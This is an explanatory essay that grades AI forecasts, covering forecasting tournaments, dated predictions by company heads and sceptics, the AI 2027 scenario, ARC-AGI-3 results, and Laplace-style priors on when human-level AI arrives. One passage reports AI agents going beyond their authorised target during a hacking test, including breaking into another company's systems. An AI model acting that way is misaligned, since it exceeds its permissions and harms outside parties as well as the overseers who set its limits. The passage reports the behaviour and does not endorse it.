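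Good forecasters were still being surprised in 2026. In January, Cotra, who had come third among the 421, predicted the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take a person, that AI would be able to complete half the time. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* that her forecast looked clearly too low by early March. In the summer she also decided that AI had already refuted her prediction that it wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but when she looked more closely, the case was ambiguous.

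### Where forecasters expected too much

The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament is the best evidence that forecasters don't always underestimate AI. Open Philanthropy funded it, and participants competed for prize money on 111 questions about benchmarks, computer hardware, numbers of research papers and the economy. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked where the outcome fell within the crowd's forecast for each of the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. The outcomes were spread evenly from the lowest percentile to the highest, as they should be if the crowd had no bias.

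The errors balanced out because they ran in opposite directions, as they had in the 2016 survey. The crowd expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and research papers. Its forecasts on the economic questions were also slightly too high, though that could be chance. When the crowd was too optimistic, it tended to be very wrong. Outcomes fell below the 10th percentile of its forecasts more often than between the 10th and the 50th, although if the forecasts were calibrated, four times as many would fall between the 10th and the 50th as below the 10th.

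It isn't clear how much these overestimates have to do with AI. Some of the hardware questions were about a list of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on when conferences are held. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after ChatGPT appeared.

The crowd did worse on this tournament than on other numerical questions. Its average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for the whole site. Higher is better on this measure, and spreading the probability evenly earns zero. An earlier analysis found that the site's yes-or-no forecasts on AI had a Brier score of 0.237, barely better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. Metaculus replied that the analysis covered only a small subset, and that its forecasts on all 152 resolved AI questions clearly beat simple baselines.

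Individual forecasters have also been too optimistic. For 2017, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage gave a 60% chance each to speech recognition being essentially solved and to progress on the video game StarCraft through deep learning. Brundage later marked both predictions as false. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 contest also overestimated carbon removal. The median expert expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

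Metaculus also has a long-running question about when a "weakly general" AI will exist. To qualify, a single system must be able to pass the SAT, interpret ambiguous sentences, play a video game, pass a Turing test and explain its choices. In August 2025 the crowd's forecast was April 2027. By July 2026 it was August 2028, so the expected wait had grown from 20 months to 25 even though almost a year had passed. If the newer date is right, the 2025 crowd expected too much.

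The new date may be no more reliable than the old one. Asterisk describes how the crowd first predicted 2055, moved to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, and then added about 15 years for no obvious reason. In April 2022 the date moved much earlier again, apparently because Google had shown that making a model bigger still improved it, which many forecasters already expected. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly changed the date. The question also requires a single system to do everything, so one neglected skill can delay the date even while the others improve quickly.

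### What a beaten forecast says about human-level AI

The same is true of human-level AI. Suppose it requires ten abilities, and forecasters expect nine of them by 2030 and the last, skilled work with the hands, in 2045. If the first nine arrive five years early and the last arrives on time, forecasters will have been too pessimistic about nine of the ten abilities, but human-level AI will still arrive in 2045. Benchmark forecasts mostly cover the abilities that are improving fastest, because people build few benchmarks for things no machine can begin to do.

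Benchmark problems are also tidier than real work. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench is meant to measure how well models do AI research, but that its tasks give quick feedback and rarely require doing several things at once. Real research can involve millions of lines of code. Beating experts on RE-Bench therefore doesn't show that a model can replace them.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues measured something closer to ordinary work. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 judgements of how well AI models did text-based tasks taken from US job descriptions. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to just over 70% in summer 2025, whereas OSWorld scores tripled in a single year. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect models to do most of these tasks acceptably 88% to 97%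 of the time by 2030. That would be an enormous change, but the study leaves out physical work, and a job usually consists of many tasks that depend on one another.

The revenue figures are the best reason to think AI's usefulness is also growing faster than expected. Customers pay for the work AI does rather than its benchmark scores, and they spent almost twice what the optimists had predicted. But revenue can rise because more people use a product for the same things, so it too is an indirect measure of ability.

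Whether benchmarks are a good guide to human-level AI is one of the main disagreements between people who expect it soon and people who don't. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades. The two could agree on every benchmark score for next year and still disagree about whether those scores are a good guide. Among the 421, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher scores than the rest, but the others were slightly more accurate, by a margin that could easily be chance.

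A more direct test is due in 2030. In its 2022 contest, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The result will depend on Bostrom's opinion of what counts as AGI.

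## How are the dated predictions of 2023 to 2026 faring?

Heads of AI companies, independent researchers and sceptics have all made dated predictions about AI. The predictions of broad, better-than-human ability that have come due have failed. The most important ones, due between the end of 2026 and mid-2028, are still open. Some narrower forecasts have done better, such as those of how long a software task AI could finish or how much companies would invest, and a few were too cautious.

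The table shows where some of the best-known predictions stood in October 2026.

| Who and when | Prediction | Due | Stated confidence | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | "Probably" | Passed, mostly false |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AI does the work of an AI researcher | 2027 | No figure | Open |
| Miles Brundage, end of 2024 | AI can do 8 of 10 hard tasks | End of 2027 | About 91%, from the odds he accepted | Open |
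| Gary Marcus, 2025 | No system does more than 4 of those 10 tasks | End of 2025 | No figure | True by his own count |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | No figure | Passed, false |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI better than people at almost everything | Early 2027 | No figure | Open |
| Sam Altman, October 2025 | Automated research intern | September 2026 | A goal | OpenAI says it has met this |
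| Sam Altman, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A goal | Open |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | "Might" for 2026 | Open |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lose its programmers than its coding AI | Mid-2028 | 50% | Open |
| Musk, August 2026 | AI does anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | No figure | Open |

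### Musk's dates

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, made the best-known failed prediction. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", as Morris reported in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (2024). HeraldLIVE's *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla's Musk* (2024) quotes a looser version from the same interview, "probably next year, within two years", which gave him until April 2026.

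*2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts for that year, marks the claim "mostly false" and adds that AI's uneven abilities make the claim hard to grade. That seems fair, since by the end of 2025 AI had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still failed more than a quarter of the computer tasks in OSWorld.

NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (2026) reports that Musk said at Davos in January 2026 that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and would be "no later than next year". On 31 August he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. A few weeks later he said it would "beat all fields" by then, or by 2028 at the latest.

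The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (2026) describes Musk's timeline as shrinking, which is true compared with 2017, when he expected AI to outperform people at everything between 2030 and 2040. Since April 2024, though, his predicted date has moved about two years later in less than two and a half years. He put it about 21 months away in April 2024, between 11 and 23 months away in January 2026, and 16 months away in August 2026, so the wait has hardly changed. He also said in 2024 that AI would overtake all of humanity combined in five years, and in January 2026 he still put that five years away.

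Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, writes that Musk simply moved the date back. Marcus has twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars, and says Musk didn't respond either time. But the predictions aren't quite the same, because the August version leaves out physical work and requires superhuman performance at everything else. Musk may also have been thinking mainly of programming, since NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk's Bold Timeline* (2026) explains that he was replying to a post about AI agents that find and exploit flaws in software.

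Marcus thinks Musk makes these predictions to raise his companies' share prices. Musk has that incentive, but so would someone who sincerely believed the dates, so his motive is hard to establish. Whatever his motive, his record is reason enough to discount his next prediction.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. By September 2025 AI was writing far less than 90% of the world's code. AI Prophecy Index (2025), an online ledger of AI forecasts, gives a range of 27% to 41% for production code, though the ledger uses AI to help with its assessments, so its figures should be treated with caution. Amodei's prediction looks better if he meant his own company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that Claude, its model, wrote over 80% of the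 code the company merged in May. That is still below 90%, eight months after the deadline, but far above the low single digits of early 2025.

Anthropic made the more important prediction in a document it sent to the US government the same month. It expected "powerful AI", broadly better than people at almost all things, by late 2026 or early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025 at the small AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tries to make this prediction testable and puts its chance of coming true at around 6%. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says a more precise one with milestones along the way would have been better. The 6% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.004 if powerful AI doesn't arrive by early 2027 and 0.88 if it does, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

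In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in a post called *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

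Human interns need help too, so this doesn't refute the claim. But OpenAI set the goal, defined it and graded it, and Altman hadn't said in advance how much help would count as failure. The 2028 goal will have the same problem unless OpenAI commits to a test before then.

### What the sceptics have committed themselves to

Marcus has been more willing than most sceptics to name dates and stake money. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Brundage, the policy researcher whose 2017 forecasts had been too optimistic. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, including writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from instructions in ordinary English and writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. If a panel of judges decides that AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000.

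At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average (20,000 ÷ 22,000). But a January 2025 copy of the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows 54 forecasters giving Marcus an 83% chance.

In 2025 Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of that year. In September 2026 he put the number solved at "approximately zero". He has an interest in a low count, and the judges haven't ruled, but zero is far below the eight in the bet. Marcus could win even if human-level AI arrived, because a machine as able as a typical professional would fail several of the tasks, such as writing a Pulitzer-worthy book.

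Marcus's predictions for 2029 are vaguer. The prediction market Manifold has a page, *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, that lists claims that "pure" language models will still make things up and that human experts will still far outclass AI in plenty of jobs. The word "pure" weakens the first claim, because companies now give their models search engines, calculators and other software. If a chatbot stopped making things up, Marcus could say that it was no longer a pure language model. The second claim comes close to predicting that human-level AI won't exist by 2029.

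*My AI Predictions for 2027*, a blog post replying to the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted that nothing particularly scary would happen by the end of 2027, and that AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself. The first prediction already looks wrong. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking ability. People may disagree about whether that was scary, but OpenAI took it seriously enough to build a new test for models that exceed their instructions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and the new model, GPT-6 Astra, did so in none. Whether the second prediction holds will depend on what counts as meaningful self-improvement.

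### Forecasts with probabilities

Some less famous forecasts are much easier to grade. Khoja's *AI and Its Consequences* gave a 90% chance that by the end of March 2027 AI agents would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. METR, which measures this, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early 2026, a year ahead of the deadline. The forecast has a Brier score of 0.01. A researcher who posts as Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar reward. None of the models did, so his forecast scores 0.36.

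According to the AI Prophecy Index, Cotra predicted that by December 2026 AI would succeed at 24-hour software tasks half the time. That soon looked too low, and in March she raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. In her predictions for 2025, she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, according to Planned Obsolescence.

*The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026) cites Cotra as one reason to take this community seriously. As a journalist in 2015, Matthews dismissed its worries about AI, and he now thinks he was badly wrong. He now works for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has funded much of the community. His other examples include Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and the author of *Situational Awareness* (2024), who projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Matthews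 says the actual figure is heading for $650 to $700 billion.

The argument has merit because these forecasters saw that AI would matter when most institutions didn't, and their one-year forecasts have been better than most people's. But the successes Matthews lists are about spending and steady improvement. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) still grades Aschenbrenner's central claim, that AI will do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, as "open".

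Even Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI revenue would reach about $100 billion a year by mid-2026 has received opposite grades. The AI Prophecy Index marks it as confirmed, but only by counting all of Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud revenue, including revenue from non-AI services such as photo storage and payroll. The scorecard does not count it as a success, citing a March estimate of at most $60 billion. That grade may now be too harsh, since Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue alone had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

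### How the *AI 2027* team graded itself

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the near future. In it, AI takes over programming early in 2027 and speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence exists by the end of that year.

*AI 2027* does not describe exactly what its writers expected to happen. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Its timeline matched Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but he had moved to a later date by the time they published. Lifland's own median for a superhuman programmer was 2030. If 2027 passes without the predicted advances, the scenario will have been wrong, but this will count less against its writers'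 own forecasts than the title suggests.

But they included many checkable details, and early in 2026 they graded the ones for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast each quantity moved compared with the story. A pace of 1 means the quantity moved as fast as in the story, and 0.5 means half as fast. At a pace of 0.75, something the story puts 18 months ahead takes 24 months.

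Overall they found a pace of about 65%. Some of the details are more informative than the average:

- The story had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, a little above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months late.
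- The leading American companies were within about two months of one another, while the story gave one of them a lead of three to nine months.

The average depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging within each category first and then across categories gives 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. To their credit, the authors reported both averages, but they preferred the lower figures because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less important than ability.

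The result for task length depends even more on which forecast it is compared with. Progress was 4% faster than a central path from the forecasters' model, but only two thirds as fast as the line on the graph they first published, because that line contained an error.

In August 2026 the authors graded the story again and found progress running at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, with Kokotajlo settling on about 75%. If that continued, AI would take over programming in mid-2027. The new estimate doesn't by itself show that progress sped up, because the authors had also changed the method. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, which had been among the slowest results. Setting old predictions aside may be reasonable, but removing a slow result raises the average even if nothing else changes.

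The forecasters gave themselves a low grade on "uplift", which is how much AI speeds up software work. They judged that it had advanced at just 17% of the predicted pace. They had assumed fairly high uplift for early 2025, but then METR ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks and found that AI made them 19% slower, although the programmers thought it had made them about 20% faster. The forecasters lowered their estimate of where uplift had started, so by the end of 2025 it had only reached roughly the level they had assumed for the beginning of the year. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, they said the grade was low mostly because they had changed their minds about the level of uplift, not its rate of growth.

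The bigger risk is in the predictions without numbers, most of which the authors judged to be on pace. They had predicted that AI companies would update their models "frequently", and counted this as correct. One reader, who had taken the word to mean retraining every day or week, would have given the prediction a B or B-minus. The same reader asked how the authors could grade a company's lead without saying which company was ahead. The authors also marked as correct a long passage about how companies train models to follow rules, though they admitted that it was already true when they published it.

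*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review by an enthusiast, rated the SWE-bench prediction more favorably than the forecasters themselves did. It called the prediction "remarkably close", since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% at the end of September. It gives an earlier Anthropic model 80%, while the forecasters give it 74.5%, probably because the review used scores from runs in which the model makes several attempts and submits the best one.

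All of these grades cover the easy part of the scenario, since the mid-2025 predictions looked only a few months ahead and the boldest claims start in 2027. A pace of 75% in 2025 and 2026 is weak evidence of whether AI will then speed up its own development as dramatically as the scenario describes. The scenario has also started to diverge from events. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but the authors say they would probably have heard by now if this had happened.

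### Kokotajlo's next date, and his last one

Kokotajlo now forecasts when AI will reach a milestone called the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the median moved slightly earlier again in August.

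The simplest version of his calculation starts from his estimates that AI currently makes programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that a company reaches the milestone when AI makes programming 20 times as fast. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19 times a programmer's unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

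The milestone's predicted date depends heavily on the first input, the uplift. METR's experiments suggest an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, while Anthropic's employees estimated 4 in an April survey. A starting value of 1.2 puts the milestone in spring 2029, and a starting value of 4 puts it in September 2027.

Kokotajlo was struck that two other methods, one using revenue and one using task length, gave almost the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three. The authors admit that they may have unconsciously steered towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first. The estimates of how many concepts Cyc would need also agreed, and their agreement was weak evidence for the same reason.

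The group has also made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. This is reasonable, because a forecaster of technology needn't also forecast politics. But if governments or companies slow development and 2028 passes without an automated coder, nobody will be able to show that the forecast was wrong. Goertzel's "if we really tried" protected his ten-year prediction in the same way.

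Kokotajlo's reputation comes from *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says "He got it all right", but immediately retracts the claim. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as he predicted, and AI matched people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. The wave of AI propaganda he expected didn't materialise. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, co-authored *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge.

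The scenario is still impressive. More than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo expected chatbots to become popular and companies to spend $100 million on training a model. For 2026, he described useful AI assistants that combined a language model's knowledge with a game-playing program's ability to pursue goals, and today's agents fit that description fairly well. His errors resemble those in the expert surveys, since he expected some abilities too late and the effect on society too soon.

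How much credit he deserves depends on what other well-informed people expected in 2021, and few of them wrote that down. The scenario is good evidence that he understands where the technology is going over a few years. It is weaker evidence that he can predict when human-level AI will arrive, because it stops before that point.

### Has it already happened?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips for AI, posted "AGI has arrived."

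The main evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small, unfamiliar computer games without instructions. Players must work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models. Four months later, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that connected it to the games.

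ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the foundation's standard software, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other version uses features designed by OpenAI to keep Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compress long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower score as the real one. The lower score is the right one for comparing companies, but customers who buy Astra also get OpenAI's features, so the higher score better reflects what the product can do.

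Astra was also efficient. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions that successful players needed on each level. With OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to solve the games.

ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and clear endings, which most real work lacks. The foundation had said when it launched the test that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it wasn't changing its standard to deny OpenAI the prize. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard software, which Astra didn't fully manage.

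Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, raised a broader objection, telling Information Age that the test measures one specific part of intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for something called "general" (*OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree*, 2026).

Outside such tests, AI's weakness is often reliability. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time at software tasks that would take a person years, provided the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. It forecasts a 90% success rate only for tasks that would take a person hours or days. A company can use a program that fails half the time if the failures are easy to spot, but not for work where mistakes are only discovered a year later.

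AI is further behind at physical work. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus that no humanoid robot in use is close to 1% as productive as a person.

Marcus was fairly generous about Astra at first. In blog comments quoted in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, he called it a genuine advance. He felt vindicated that it solved the games by writing compact symbolic descriptions of them, because he had argued for years that AI needed symbols. He objected that Huang's post offered "no evidence and no definitions".

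Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees with Marcus about Huang but accuses him of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped develop a published definition of AGI, but he answered the claims about Astra by pointing to the ten tasks in his bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The criticism is fair, because if AGI means matching an ordinary educated adult, failing to write a prize-winning novel doesn't count against Astra, though making up facts does.

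Huang's standard is at the other extreme. Earlier in 2026 he told an interviewer that AGI existed, by which he meant an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. R&D World reports that in the same conversation he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

| Standard | Met by October 2026? |
|---|---|
| An agent creates a billion-dollar app that soon fades | Huang says yes |
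| Solves unfamiliar games as efficiently as people | Yes with OpenAI's software, not fully without it |
| Acquires any skill as efficiently as a human | Nobody has shown this |
| Does 90% of knowledge-work jobs | No |
| Does 8 of the 10 tasks in the Marcus–Brundage bet | No, by Marcus's count |
| Does every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) | No |

The fourth row is closest to how most people would understand the predictions in this section, except those about physical work. OpenAI has strong reasons to automate its own research, employs people who know its models well, and has set itself a public deadline. It still reports that people direct the work, and it doesn't expect to fully automate a researcher until 2028. If AI can't yet do that job without people, it is unlikely to be doing nine tenths of other jobs.

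## How much should past failures count against a new short date?

When someone predicts human-level AI within ten years, a common reply is that experts have been saying this since the 1950s and have always been wrong. Muehlhauser studied the early forecasts partly to test this reply. The version he had often heard was that people have repeatedly over-hyped AI, so today's projections are probably too optimistic as well.

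Past failures are a good reason not to take a new prediction at face value, but they are weak evidence that human-level AI is far away. Two simple calculations illustrate the difference, though neither is a forecast.

### What one more "soon" is worth

Suppose someone gives human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving in the next ten years, and then hears prominent researchers say that it will. How much this should change her mind depends on how often researchers say such things when they are right, compared with when they are wrong. Say they do it in 90% of decades just before arrival and in 60% of all other decades. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

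(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

If false alarms are more common, and researchers say "soon" in 85% of the other decades, her estimate becomes 0.18 / 0.86, or about 21%. If they say it in 90% of all decades, her estimate stays at 20%.

A long history of false alarms makes a new short date nearly worthless as evidence that human-level AI is near, but doesn't turn it into evidence against arrival. Someone who raised her estimate to 80% because she believed the researchers should lower it most of the way back, but someone who was already at 20% has no reason to drop to 5%. An estimate of 20% should fall only if optimistic predictions are rarer just before arrival than at other times, perhaps because companies close to success keep quiet. The failed predictions can't show that, since they all come from decades when human-level AI wasn't about to arrive.

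Nobody can measure the 90%, for the same reason. The false-alarm rate is a bit easier to think about. Researchers mostly stopped giving dates after about 1973, so the rate was well below 100% for the field as a whole. It is higher for published predictions, which lean towards early dates. It also varies from person to person. Someone who has said "soon" every year for a decade will probably say it next year whatever happens, so their next prediction provides almost no evidence.

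Counting every optimist separately would also be a mistake. If ten company heads say "soon", applying the 90% and 60% figures once for each of them raises a 20% probability to 94%. That would be right only if the ten had formed their views independently, but they see the same results and compete for the same investors.

Past failures don't count against evidence a predictor offers besides the claim itself. If a researcher says "soon" because recent models have beaten most forecasts of their exam and mathematics scores, those scores need to be weighed separately, because Simon's mistakes in 1957 have no bearing on them.

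### Seventy years without success

A better version of the sceptic's argument is based only on the field's results, not its predictions. Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI for 70 years, since the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, and haven't succeeded.

In a similar problem, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the past *n* days. His answer, known as the rule of succession, is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is the share of days with a sunrise if the person had seen two extra days, one with a sunrise and one without. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, call the rule the oldest Bayesian account of this kind of reasoning after Bayes's own.

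For AI, each year without success counts as a sunrise. After *n* such years, the chance that the next year also fails is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If it does, the chance that the following year fails too is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and the pattern continues. The chance that all of the next *m* years fail is the product of the first *m* fractions, which simplifies to (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of success within *m* years is therefore *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 70 years without success, the chance of success within the next 10 is 10/81, or about 12%.

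| Year | Years without success | Chance of success in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 0 | 91% |
| 1966 | 10 | 48% |
| 1986 | 30 | 24% |
| 2006 | 50 | 16% |
| 2026 | 70 | 12% |
| 2036 | 80 | 11% (if there is still no success) |

Years of failure lower the estimate, most of all at the start. The first ten years nearly halve it, but ten more from now would lower it by only about one percentage point. The number of failed predictions has no effect, so the table would be the same if Simon and Minsky had never given a date.

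The 91% in the first row is absurd. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, traces it to Laplace's rule starting from a 50% chance of success in the first year, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. Starting too high also leaves today's figure too high. People discussing the rule on the forum LessWrong, under *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*, make the same complaint. They also object, in the other direction, that the chance of success should rise from year to year as technology improves instead of staying constant.

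The answer also depends, oddly, on how long a "trial" lasts. Davidson shows that the chance of success in the first decade would have been 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, propose a correction. After *n* years without success, it gives a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m*) for the next *m* years, which is 12.5% for the next ten years after 70 years of failure. By then trial length makes little difference even without the correction, since two-year trials give 12.2% and one-month trials 12.5%.

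### A more realistic starting point

Davidson wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, and asks what someone should believe who went into isolation in 1956 and heard only two things each year: how much effort was going into AI, and that nobody had built AGI yet. (By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.) He keeps Laplace's method but lets the user choose the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/*N*, the chance of success in the next *m* years after *n* failures becomes:

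*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson's best guess for *N* is 300, which gives a probability of 10/379, or 2.6%, for the ten years from 2026.

The formula also depends on how fast failures should lower the estimate, which Davidson controls with a number of "virtual successes", imagined successes from before the count begins. If the first-year chance is 1 in 100 and a century of failure follows, the yearly chance falls to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, as in the formula above. With ten, it falls only to 1 in 110, which he considers too small a drop, and with a tenth of one it falls to 1 in 1,100, which he considers too large.

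He gets his 1 in 300 by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to do:

- He lists 11 ambitious goals that serious scientific fields achieved, with a median time of 75 years. Allowing for the failures that such a list leaves out, he takes 1 in 300 as a cautious estimate and 1 in 50 as an optimistic one.
- History contains perhaps two developments that changed work and society as much as AGI might, which suggests a chance below 1 in 130.
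- An unsolved mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, though he doubts that building AGI is much like proving a theorem.

Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak, and would accept anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the report, gives his first-year chance as 4%, but that is his estimate for success by 2036.)

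Under Davidson's best guess, past failures hardly matter. The chance of AGI within ten years would have been 3.2% in 1956, and seventy years of failure have lowered it by less than a fifth, to 2.6%. Anyone who gives such a low figure today is relying mainly on the belief that AGI was always likely to take centuries. Davidson similarly argues that the failures up to 2020 could lower an estimate for AGI by 2036 only to a little under 5%, and that anything much lower has to come from what someone expected before the research began.

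Past failures should lower an optimist's forecast much more. Someone who gave AGI a 1 in 10 chance in the first year would have given it 53% for the first decade, and should now give 11% for the next decade. Davidson also considers someone who in 1956 gave equal weight to first-year chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. By 2020 those weights should have shifted to about 7%, 36% and 56%. The founders' failures should therefore count heavily against the view that AGI is easy, but they do little to settle whether it will take a century or a millennium.

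### Counting research and computing instead of years

A year of AI research in 1960 involved far fewer people than a year does now, so Davidson also counts trials by effort. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total amount of AI research done so far. In another, it is a 1% increase in the most computing anyone has used to develop a single system. The table shows his estimates, as of 2020, of the chance of AGI by 2036.

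| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Counting by research gives a higher figure than counting by calendar years because AI research grows faster than research in an ordinary field. Davidson assumes that research typically grows by 4.3% a year, the American average since 1930, and that AI research grows by about 11%, based on the number of papers. Each calendar year of AI research therefore counts as about two and a half ordinary years. The 64 years up to 2020 become about 159 failures, and the next 16 years become about 40 new chances, so the formula gives 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%. The same calculation for the ten years from 2026 gives about 5%, roughly double the figure for calendar years.

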